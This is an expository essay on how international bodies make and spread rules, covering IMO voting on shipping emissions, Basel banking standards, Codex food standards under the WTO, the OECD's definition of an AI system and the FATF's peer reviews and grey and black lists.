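Consensus is a little easier to reach than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent instead of voting for it. The states that must carry out a consensus decision have at least tolerated it, but a few governments can hold up even a summary of the discussion. In November 2026 Japan and Singapore led informal talks on ship emissions in an IMO working group. Most of the states that spoke supported the existing draft rules, but the group did not adopt the summary of the talks because some members objected, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

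Majority voting allows a body to act against the wishes of powerful members. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, although Russia and China voted against. But the finding did not get the inspectors any more access, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency within weeks, after Israeli and American air strikes. Narrow majorities can also produce standards that nearly half of the voters do not want to apply, as when the Codex commission adopted a limit for a livestock drug by 69 votes to 67 in 2012.

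Weighted voting gives more power to the states whose money or cooperation the body needs. It also makes the weights hard to change. Members of the International Monetary Fund agreed in December 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the reform took effect only in January 2016 because it needed American consent, which Congress took five years to give.

*International AI Institutions* leaves open whether an AI body should decide by consensus or by simple majority. A body can also use different rules for different decisions and choose what happens when a government does not respond.

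### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

The early conventions of the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, had the same kind of rule that is still delaying the enlargement of the IAEA's Board. An amendment entered into force only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

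In the early 1970s the IMO reversed the rule, so an amendment now enters into force on a set date unless enough states object before then. Under the 1974 safety convention, objections stop most technical amendments only if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

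The pollution convention, known as MARPOL, has a similar rule. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt an amendment. Governments then have at least ten months to object, and unless enough of them do, the amendment enters into force six months later. Together these periods make up the 16-month minimum that the shipowners' association BIMCO cites in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

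Counting tonnage as well as states protects the countries that register the most ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than two-fifths of the world fleet, so they need few allies to block an amendment, while other countries need a third of the parties.

A state that objects on its own is not subject to the amendment, but its shipowners gain little from the objection. Parties to MARPOL must not treat ships from countries outside the rules more favourably in their ports than other ships, so a ship on international routes will usually have to comply anyway. Even a very powerful government has few ways to escape an amendment once it has passed, so opponents have good reason to fight it before adoption.

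### The vote on shipping emissions

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a draft amendment to MARPOL that would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that missed the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would go into a fund. The vote was 63 to 16 with 24 abstentions, after the American delegation had walked out, according to Pacific news agency PINA. Approval only allowed the text to circulate. Formal adoption was due at a special session in London from 14 to 17 October 2025.

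On the second day of that session, the United States proposed to replace tacit with explicit acceptance. Two-thirds of the parties would then have had to accept the framework in writing (Lloyd's List, *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*). American delegates argued that such a divisive measure called for the slower procedure. Most countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual rule, although China, which supported the framework itself, seemed to favour the change. BIMCO considers this the crucial dispute of the week. Under explicit acceptance, the whole framework might never have entered into force. Some requirements might also have become retroactive, because the draft's fixed dates assumed a 16-month wait.

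The committee never voted on that question. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. The motion needed only a simple majority, as Riviera reports in *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

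Different groups of states voted in April, when 63 supported the framework, and in October, when 49 opposed delaying it, although many people compared the two counts. Only parties to the relevant annex of MARPOL can vote on amending it, and ENGINE's *US ramps up pressure but hope lingers at the IMO* counts 108 of them among the IMO's 176 members. In October, 127 delegations voted or abstained. If both figures are right, at least 19 of them could not have voted on the framework itself. Opponents of the framework therefore benefited from a procedural motion because it needed a smaller majority and let more states vote.

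They also had help from outside the meeting. A week before the vote, the State Department publicly threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the framework (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*). Nine diplomats gave further details to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek (*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*). American officials reportedly told one Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and warned Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. European officials described similar threats, including the loss of relatives' visas (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025, *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*).

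The diplomats spoke anonymously, and the American government denies intimidating anyone. However, it acknowledges derailing the deal and says it openly set out the possible consequences, such as visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

The number of votes the pressure changed is harder to establish. A State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that joint work with Saudi Arabia had helped countries with existing reservations to vote against the framework. Some reservations were certainly genuine. BIMCO calls support for the framework "less than impressive" even in April, when many states abstained. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained in October, breaking with most of the EU. Still, the margin was only eight votes, so five countries switching sides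 would have reversed the result.

The delay has since grown. In the spring of 2026 the committee set up a working group and planned to resume the special session on 4 December, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). In a submission to the IMO, the United States again asked for explicit acceptance. When the committee met on 30 November, it used the special session's reserved day for its own discussions, so no vote on adoption was possible, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported.

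Instead, members approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emission targets with a single level that would split into two at an unspecified date, and leaves the targets themselves undecided. Companies could also invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the money. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes to the next session.

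IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that sacrificing unity to push the framework through could make it harder to agree on guidelines, verification and certification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since the IMO relies on governments to enforce its conventions and cannot do so itself. But the compromise has set back the framework's supporters. The island states originally wanted a flat levy on all emissions, accepted the framework as a concession, and are now negotiating over a weaker version of it.

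The committee will meet again for one day on 8 April 2027, and the special session could resume on 15 October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. These dates fit MARPOL's minimum periods. A draft amendment must circulate for six months before adoption, so a text approved in April could be adopted in October and enter into force 16 months later, in February 2029. The outline aims for entry into force in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in 2030. This schedule could not be met if there were another long delay or if the amendment required explicit acceptance.

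### How mandates grow and lapse

The shipping dispute is partly about the IMO's mandate. Several delegations argued in November 2026 that mandatory payments lie outside the relevant part of MARPOL, but the IMO's legal staff had earlier advised that the parties could include them. Bodies usually take on new work through interpretations of this kind because formally amending a founding treaty is difficult.

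Bodies without a treaty can widen their mandates more easily. The G7 first gave the FATF a mandate of about a year, and it dealt only with money from the drug trade. Ministers then renewed the mandate for fixed terms. Members added the financing of terrorism in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, and had added the financing of weapons of mass destruction by 2012. In April 2019, a year before the last fixed term was due to end, ministers made the mandate open-ended, and they now meet every two years to oversee the FATF.

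A renewal date lets members close a body that is no longer needed, but if renewal can be vetoed, a single government can also close one that is doing its job. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia, which the panel was investigating for arms deals with North Korea, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up a monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

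If members fail to agree on a body's future, a fixed-term body closes and an open-ended one continues. An open-ended mandate therefore protects a body from its opponents, much as tacit acceptance protects an amendment, but it also makes it harder to close a body that is no longer useful.

Funding can change a body's mandate in practice without any formal amendment. In the early 2020s, members' fixed contributions covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's spending. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions that donors had earmarked for particular purposes, so donors' priorities strongly influenced which parts of its very broad mandate the organisation carried out. The IMO charges its members largely by the tonnage of their fleets, which puts Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands among its biggest contributors. Such a rule makes a body less dependent on the largest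 economies but more dependent on the industry it regulates.

The secretariat also has influence, mainly because it drafts the texts. When nearly 200 governments have only a few days to negotiate, delegates rarely write a text from scratch, so whoever writes the first draft decides which options they discuss. In 2019 the OECD's members were divided between three proposals for taxing multinational companies. The secretariat published its own "unified approach", which combined elements of all three, and within months the negotiating countries accepted it as the basis for their talks.

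Secretariats also advise on procedure, often out of public view. Most accounts of the shipping case credit Saudi Arabia with the motion to adjourn, but *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the IMO secretariat suggested the vote. Both may be true, because a chair would normally ask the staff how to handle such a motion.

Even a well-placed draft needs countries' consent. The OECD's tax proposal led to a political agreement among more than 130 countries in 2021. Its first part, which would let countries tax some of the profits of large companies that sell there, needed a treaty to take effect. That treaty missed its mid-2024 deadline for signature, largely because the United States would not commit to it.

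## From voluntary standard to national law

The OECD's plan to tax multinational companies stalled because it needed a new treaty. Most non-binding standards that become law do so without one, by three routes:

- The negotiators also regulate. Officials agree on a text abroad and then write it into the rules they make at home, as bank supervisors do with the Basel standards.
- A treaty refers to the standard. Parties to the treaty then face legal consequences if they depart from a text that nobody had to follow before. Food standards gained legal weight in this way in 1995.
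- Lawmakers copy it. A parliament or regulator takes over the text without any duty to do so, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

### How a Basel standard becomes a banking rule

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from its shareholders and can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel standards set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank that has lent €100 million to companies at a weight of 100 per cent and €100 million to homeowners at 50 per cent has risk-weighted assets of €150 million. At the Basel III minimum of 4.5 per cent, it needs €6.75 million of the highest-quality capital, before any buffers.

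The Basel Committee published the Basel I accord in 1988, Basel II in 2004 and Basel III in 2010, and completed Basel III with a final package in December 2017. Basel I used a few fixed risk weights. Basel II let large banks estimate risks with their own models, which usually produced lower capital requirements. The final package limits this reduction with an "output floor", which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard weights.

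A text goes through these steps:

1. The committee publishes a draft, takes comments and agrees on a final version by consensus. The governors and heads of supervision to whom it reports then endorse the text.
2. Members take it home with a common deadline. A country that misses the deadline or changes the content pays no formal legal price, as *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023) points out.
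3. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies publish a joint proposal, invite comments and adopt a final rule. Congress does not have to vote.
4. In the EU, the European Commission drafts a law, which the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers must both accept.
5. The committee compares the result with its own text and publishes a grade.

The committee began this grading in 2012 as the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Experts from other member countries review a jurisdiction's published rules and award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. They look mainly at how much each gap could affect the capital of internationally active banks. Several countries amended their rules during their assessments, so officials evidently cared about the outcome.

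A bad grade from the Basel Committee carries no penalty. In December 2014 the committee found the United States largely compliant with Basel III and the EU materially non-compliant, partly because EU law allows banks to hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The EU kept this discount and in 2019 extended it to larger loans.

### Why the United States and the EU departed from their own accords

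The United States and the EU have more influence in Basel than anyone else, so they should find the standards easy to accept. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*, shows that each of them nevertheless failed to comply with one of two successive accords:

| Accord | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II (2004) | Final rule in December 2007, after the deadline and with major changes | Law agreed in June 2006 |
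| Basel III (2010) | Final rule in 2013, largely compliant | Law adopted in 2013, materially non-compliant |

She attributes this to different people having influence at each stage. Regulators negotiate in Basel without a formal mandate from their legislatures. Large international banks follow the talks from the start, and the committee relies on their technical knowledge. Small domestic banks and elected politicians take little part until the text has to be put into national law. By then the costs are visible, and small banks have an advantage over large ones because almost every constituency has small banks.

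The Federal Reserve was the main force behind Basel II. Negotiations began in 1999, but Congress held its first hearing only in February 2003. American regulators decided to apply the accord to about a dozen large banks, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets, and to leave roughly 7,000 others under Basel I. Then an official study estimated that capital requirements would fall by about 15 per cent on average, and by more than 26 per cent at half of the large banks. Community banks complained that this would give their biggest competitors an unfair advantage, and members of both parties supported them. The federal deposit insurer worried about financial stability. The regulators delayed the rule and limited the reductions, and in practice the United States had not implemented Basel II when the financial crisis broke out.

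In the EU, Basel II made much less difference to competition between banks. A study for the Commission estimated that its effect on capital would range from a 3 per cent cut to a 2 per cent rise, and many smaller banks could use a simple version of the internal models, so they had no reason to oppose it.

Basel III reversed the positions. Its drafters had in mind banks that raise money by issuing shares. Many German savings and cooperative banks relied instead on hybrids, which combine features of debt and shares, and French groups counted the capital of their insurance businesses a second time in the bank. The accord banned both practices. European banks then lobbied in Brussels alongside associations of small businesses, which feared losing credit. During the negotiations in 2012, a British Treasury minister complained, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement". The final law allowed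 some hybrids and the double counting.

American community banks also campaigned against Basel III. Their petition had more than 14,000 signatures, over 50 senators wrote to the regulators in support, and the final rule gave small banks some relief. The United States still got a better grade than the EU. A likely reason is that the Basel standards cover only internationally active banks, so American regulators could make concessions to small banks without departing much from the accord. The EU applies its law to all banks, so a concession to savings banks also weakened the rules for the largest ones.

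Two accords in two jurisdictions are too few to prove a general theory, and Quaglia examines only whether countries adopt the rules, not whether supervisors enforce them or banks follow them. But the comparison rules out some simpler explanations. The United States and the EU both have many actors who can block a law, and both remained powerful throughout, so neither factor explains why their positions reversed.

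It also shows why complying with a standard is not always good policy. If the United States had adopted Basel II on time, its largest banks would have entered the crisis with less capital. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* argues that the committee's standards contributed to the crisis, partly because they relied heavily on banks' own assessments of risk.

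### The final Basel III package in late 2026

The final package was due to take effect in January 2022, but the committee delayed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. By early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule.

American regulators first proposed a rule to implement the final Basel III standards in 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19 per cent, and the industry ran a coordinated campaign against it, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the later changes. Michael Barr, who had championed the proposal, stepped down as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in early 2025, and his successor, Michelle Bowman, changed direction. In March 2026 three federal agencies published new proposals, which the Federal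 Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) presents as a way to simplify requirements and match them more closely to risk. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 in favour, with Barr, still a governor, voting against, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

Bowman and Barr disagree about how far the proposal departs from Basel. In her *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (Bowman, 2026), she calls the deviations "modest" and argues that regulators should ask whether a rule suits American banks, not whether it matches the international text. Some deviations follow from the American law on credit ratings, and she says the largest, a ban on internal models for credit risk, makes American requirements stricter than those abroad. If the committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take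 part.

In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 material deviations that weaken the Basel standard. Together with changes to the stress tests, he says, the package would lower the largest banks' requirements for the highest-quality capital by 4.8 per cent. He objects most strongly to the treatment of market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Basel uses the standard calculation to set a floor under the banks' own models, but the American proposal would use it as a cap. Suppose the standard calculation gives a requirement of 100 and a bank's model gives 60. An output floor of 72.5 per cent would raise the requirement to 72.5, while under the American proposal it would stay at 60. If the model gave 120, the cap would reduce the requirement to 100.

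Bowman is right that some deviations make the rules stricter, but a ban on credit-risk models does not address the objection about trading. She told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025. Before 2026 it had twice postponed the market-risk rules, known in the industry as FRTB, so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. In May 2026 the Commission was planning permanent changes for the same reason, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. The American position on the output floor also left the EU with hard decisions about its own floor, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026).

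The Commission then acted on 4 June. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes a three-year delay to see what the United States and Britain would do. Alves (2026), in *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado*, describes a cushion that leaves the framework in place but protects banks for three years from a sudden rise in their requirements. On both accounts, the stricter requirements would not take full effect in 2027. According to Bautzer's *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (2026), the relief did little to encourage European banks to use internal models. Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) reported that the Commission was still working on the permanent version in December.

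Britain had also postponed its rules more than once. At the start of 2026 its regulator planned to apply most of them from January 2027 and the part on internal models for market risk from January 2028.

None of the three has rejected the standard, and all still describe their own rules by how they differ from it. But the deadline is voluntary, so no government can be sure that the others will keep to it, and banks under strict capital rules can lose business to foreign competitors under looser ones. Each government therefore watches the others. Barr warned in March that a weak American rule could start a "race to the bottom". The EU's later decisions fit this warning, although its earlier delays show that European doubts predated the American proposal.

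The American case also shows a limit to one advantage of sending regulators to negotiate. The agency that helped write the package had the power to apply it, but replacing one senior official was enough to turn a strict proposal into a lenient one. The EU applied most of the package earlier, even though its law had to pass a parliament that took no part in the talks.

This route therefore works best when the negotiators have rule-making powers, stay in office long enough to use them and can exempt the domestic groups that would lose most. It fails when those groups find allies in the legislature, or when a major competitor delays adopting the standard and everyone else waits.

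### Codex standards and the World Trade Organization

For three decades, governments faced no legal consequences for ignoring the Codex commission's standards on matters such as additives, hygiene and pesticide residues. The commission asked each country to formally declare which standards it accepted, and many never did.

That changed in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work. One of its founding treaties, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from hazards such as contaminated food and pests. It gives international standards legal weight through three provisions:

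- Members must base their measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement allows otherwise. For food safety, an annex names the standards of the Codex commission.
- If a measure conforms to such a standard, WTO judges presume that it is lawful.
- A member can choose a stricter measure, but it needs a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment.

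Codex standards are still voluntary in that no government has to adopt them. But a government that follows them is largely safe from legal challenge, while one with stricter rules may have to defend the science behind them before a trade tribunal. If it loses and doesn't change the rules, the complaining country can impose trade sanctions.

The first major test was the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American and Canadian farmers used widely. In July 1995, a few months after the WTO agreement took effect, Codex approved the use of five of the hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban. A panel found against the EU, partly because the ban was not based on the Codex standards. In 1998 the appeal tribunal corrected the panel on this point, ruling that "basing" a measure on a standard does not mean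 conforming to it and that states had not agreed to make Codex standards binding. The EU still lost, because it had no adequate risk assessment.

The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose sanctions worth $116.8 million a year, and the dispute ended in practice ten years later with a deal on imports of hormone-free beef. A large economy could therefore ignore a Codex standard if it accepted the cost of sanctions.

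Peru had more success in a dispute over tinned fish. EU rules reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, but a 1978 Codex standard allowed other species to use it if the label made the difference clear. Peru challenged the EU rules under a similar clause in another WTO treaty, on technical barriers to trade, and won in 2002. The EU then changed its labelling rules. The governments that approved the standard in 1978 could not have known that it would decide a trade dispute.

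### The vote on ractopamine

After 1995, Codex delegates knew that a standard might be used against their own country, and negotiations about a few products turned into trade disputes. The clearest case is ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed it, but the EU and China, which has about half of the world's pigs, did not.

The expert committee that advises Codex on veterinary drugs had judged small residues safe and proposed limits, such as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle. The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that the data on people were too weak because the only human study had involved six healthy men. The commission could not reach a consensus for several years, and in July 2012 it adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

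The EU immediately announced that it would keep its ban, and China kept its ban too. But three weeks after the vote, Taiwan's legislature opened the way for beef containing ractopamine, and its health ministry set the limit at the Codex level. Taiwan is a member of the WTO but not of Codex, so it had no vote on the standard. The United States had also tied progress in trade talks to the issue, and it is hard to say how much the standard added to that pressure. The standard did give Taiwan's government a scientific argument for an unpopular decision.

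The two-vote margin damaged the standard's authority. The presumption in the WTO agreement makes sense if a Codex standard represents broad scientific agreement, but a vote this close suggests that governments disagreed about the evidence, or about whether evidence should decide the question. European delegates argued that consumers' wishes and animal welfare also mattered. The commission had to vote again in 2023 over zilpaterol, a related drug.

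A treaty that refers to a standard can give it legal force in more than 160 countries at once, without separate legislation on each text. This requires a treaty that governments value for other reasons, a clause that names the standard-setter and a tribunal whose rulings have consequences. All three existed in 1995, but the WTO's appeal tribunal has since stopped working, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to it. Another weakness is that legal force gives governments a reason to intervene in texts they would more readily leave to experts if little depended on them.

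### The OECD's definition of an AI system

A country can copy an intergovernmental standard without signing a treaty or taking part in the negotiations. In May 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental text on the subject. Like the OECD's other recommendations, it is not binding. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that it served as the basis for the G20's principles and that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries signed up to it.

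The recommendation includes a definition of an AI system, which the OECD revised in November 2023. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, both from 2024, use almost the same words. The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
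| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers" from its input "how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs include "content" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on surroundings | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Same as OECD 2023 |

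The AI Act's definition takes most of its wording from the OECD's 2023 version but its phrase on autonomy from the 2019 version. The OECD's 2023 text says in a separate sentence that systems differ in their autonomy, whereas the AI Act makes autonomy part of the definition. According to the Act's preamble, this means that an AI system has some independence from human involvement. The Act therefore does not cover a program that a person operates entirely by hand.

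The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 used a different definition, which covered software built with any of the techniques on a list, including statistical methods. Critics objected that it would catch ordinary programs and soon become outdated. The OECD text offered an alternative that other governments had already accepted. Influence ran in both directions, however. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 contained the words "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD adopted them. Many of the same governments took part in both discussions, and the OECD finished its revision just before the final negotiations on the AI Act in December.

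The same words have very different legal effects in the AI Act and the convention. As an EU regulation, the AI Act binds companies directly, without national laws to implement it. It also applies to providers outside the EU if what their systems produce affects people in the EU. The most serious violations can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, no signatory had ratified the convention as of March 2026, so it did not yet bind anyone.

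Governments have adopted a shared definition, which is easy to accept because it imposes no duties by itself. They have been much less willing to copy one another's duties. The shared definition still helps companies, because they need to work out only once which of their products might fall under the rules. However, courts and regulators in each jurisdiction will interpret it separately. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, exclude some simple forecasting and optimisation methods that another authority might include.

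A law that copies an international definition also does not change automatically when the original is revised. The United States Congress put the OECD's 2019 wording into a law on AI research in 2020 and did not change it when the OECD revised the definition. American and European law therefore contain different versions of the definition, and neither legislature has to follow the next revision.

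### Why countries copy standards they did not write

The Basel Committee designed its standards for large international banks, but they have spread far beyond its 28 member jurisdictions. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) presents a four-year research project on the reasons for this spread, covering eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It opens with the example of Iran. In January 2016, three days after governments had lifted economic sanctions, the head of Iran's central bank promised to adopt the latest Basel standards quickly. He wanted to convince foreign banks that it was safe to do business with Iranian ones.

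The project found that this kind of reputation was one of the main reasons for adopting the standards. Regulators and large local banks want to look sound to foreign investors and to supervisors in countries where the banks hope to open branches. Politicians who want to attract international capital support them. Regulators also pick up ideas from international policy circles, where officials treat the latest standard as best practice. A country with few specialists can also save money by using a text that others have written and tested.

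Several groups have reasons to resist. Politicians may want to keep control over who gets bank credit, which is harder under international rules. Small domestic banks oppose the cost, as they did in the United States. Supervisors may doubt that they can run a system designed for banks with trillions of dollars in assets. Jones finds that very few of these regulators adopted the standards in full. Some follow each new accord closely, others adopt only a few parts, and some still use rules based on the simple standards of the 1980s. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out for decades and directed credit towards state projects, had little reason to seek approval abroad and kept the older rules.

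This variation is evidence against the view that poor countries simply have to obey the financial powers. It is weaker evidence on how much each motive matters, because eleven case studies can show how officials reasoned but cannot separate concern for reputation from pressure by lenders and markets. A government that adopts a standard for its reputation needs the text in its law more than it needs supervisors who can apply it. Copying a standard is most likely to change how banks behave where it also solves a problem the country has and regulators feel free to leave out the parts that do not fit.

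## Peer review, public lists and market pressure

A government that adopts a standard for its reputation can get away with a weak version if outsiders cannot tell the difference. Peer review, in which members assess one another's conduct against an agreed standard, helps outsiders see the difference. The FATF relies on peer review more than most bodies do. It publishes reports on individual countries and puts the worst performers on a public list. The list has no legal force of its own, but banks and investors react to it, and governments change their laws to get off it.

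### Separate ratings for laws and results

The FATF's standard consists of 40 Recommendations, which it first issued in 1990 and last rewrote as a whole in 2012. The FATF asks governments to criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, to freeze terrorists' assets, and to require banks to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and firms that deal in crypto-assets have similar duties. Governments must also be able to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

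Assessors rate each country's laws and its results separately:

| | Ratings for laws ("technical compliance") | Ratings for results ("effectiveness") |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the necessary laws and institutions in place? | Does the system work in practice? |
| Items rated | 40 Recommendations | 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers |
| Grades | Compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant | High, substantial, moderate, low |
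| Main evidence | Legal texts, mostly read before the visit | Statistics, case files and interviews |

A high FATF grade for "effectiveness" means that a country's system works well, whether or not the FATF had anything to do with it. Scholars of international bodies study effectiveness in a different sense.

### The evaluation

The procedures that the FATF (2024) uses for its current round of evaluations describe the process in detail. It has six main stages:

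1. Selection. The plenary, where all members meet, decides the order of evaluations, mainly by the time since a country's last one. The team usually consists of five or six experts from other governments, including at least one lawyer, one financial specialist and one law enforcement officer. FATF staff support them.
2. Desk review. Seven months before the visit, the country submits information on its laws, and other governments report how well it has cooperated with their investigations. The assessors send the country two drafts of their legal analysis before they arrive.
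3. Visit. The team spends 13 to 16 working days in the country, mainly checking results. It meets ministries, police and supervisors as well as banks and other firms, and can ask officials to leave the room when it talks to firms.
4. Draft. The team writes a report with provisional grades. The country comments on two drafts and meets the team in person. Three outside reviewers, who must come from other countries than the assessors, check whether the analysis supports the grades.
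5. Plenary. At least 29 weeks after the visit, members discuss the report for three or four hours, concentrating on about five disputed issues, and adopt it.
6. Publication. The FATF publishes the report after a final quality check and sends the responsible minister a list of the most important reforms.

Reviewers who are also colleagues might go easy on one another, but this is harder because the plenary can change the assessors' text only by consensus. Consensus elsewhere lets a single government block a decision, but here it protects the report, because a country that wants a better grade must persuade every other member. The country can still bargain with the assessors earlier, when fewer people are involved.

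The new round began in 2024 and, according to the FATF (2022), will last six years. In October 2025 the FATF adopted its first two reports under the new rules, on Belgium and Malaysia (FATF, 2025). Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and the FATF adopted those on Canada and Turkey in June (FATF, 2026).

### Follow-up and referral

What happens after the report depends on the grades. Countries with good grades report on their own progress after three years. Countries with weaker grades, such as a single "low" for results, also report after three years, but experts from other members analyse what they have done. The weakest go to a separate group, the International Co-operation Review Group. A country qualifies if it meets any one of these four conditions:

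- It fails 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations, meaning that its grade is "partially compliant" or "non-compliant".
- It fails three or more of the six most basic ones, on the two criminal offences, terrorists' assets, customer checks, record keeping and suspicious transactions.
- Its results are low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- Its results are low on at least six outcomes.

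A country could therefore pass all 40 Recommendations and still qualify because its police and courts achieve too little. A country also qualifies if it refuses to take part in the FATF's network or to allow its report to be published promptly.

These thresholds date from the October 2024 version of the procedures, which the FATF amended again in June 2026. Under the 2024 version, a country that qualifies generally gets a year to improve. The FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with a financial sector above $10 billion. The least developed countries normally get two years, and the FATF can leave them out of active review if it agrees they pose no significant risk.

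When the time is up, a regional group of reviewers examines what the country has done. If major problems remain, the group agrees on an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. A country that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress afterwards, faces a harsher public statement. In the most serious cases, the FATF puts it on the list of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", known as the black list.

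### The lists of 30 October 2026

The FATF updates both lists in February, June and October. In June 2026, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions. The plenary in October removed Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco and added nobody, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The lists have since been as follows:

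| List | Jurisdictions | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consider the published weaknesses when analysing risks |
| Black | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures, such as restrictions on business with their banks |
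| Black | Myanmar | Closer checks on customers and transactions, known as enhanced due diligence |

Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), based on a notice from the US Treasury, confirms that the black list did not change. Vietnam could be next to face harsher treatment. The deadlines for ten items in its action plan expired in May 2025, and the FATF will consider its next steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027. Myanmar could face countermeasures on the same date.

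### How a list without legal sanctions causes harm

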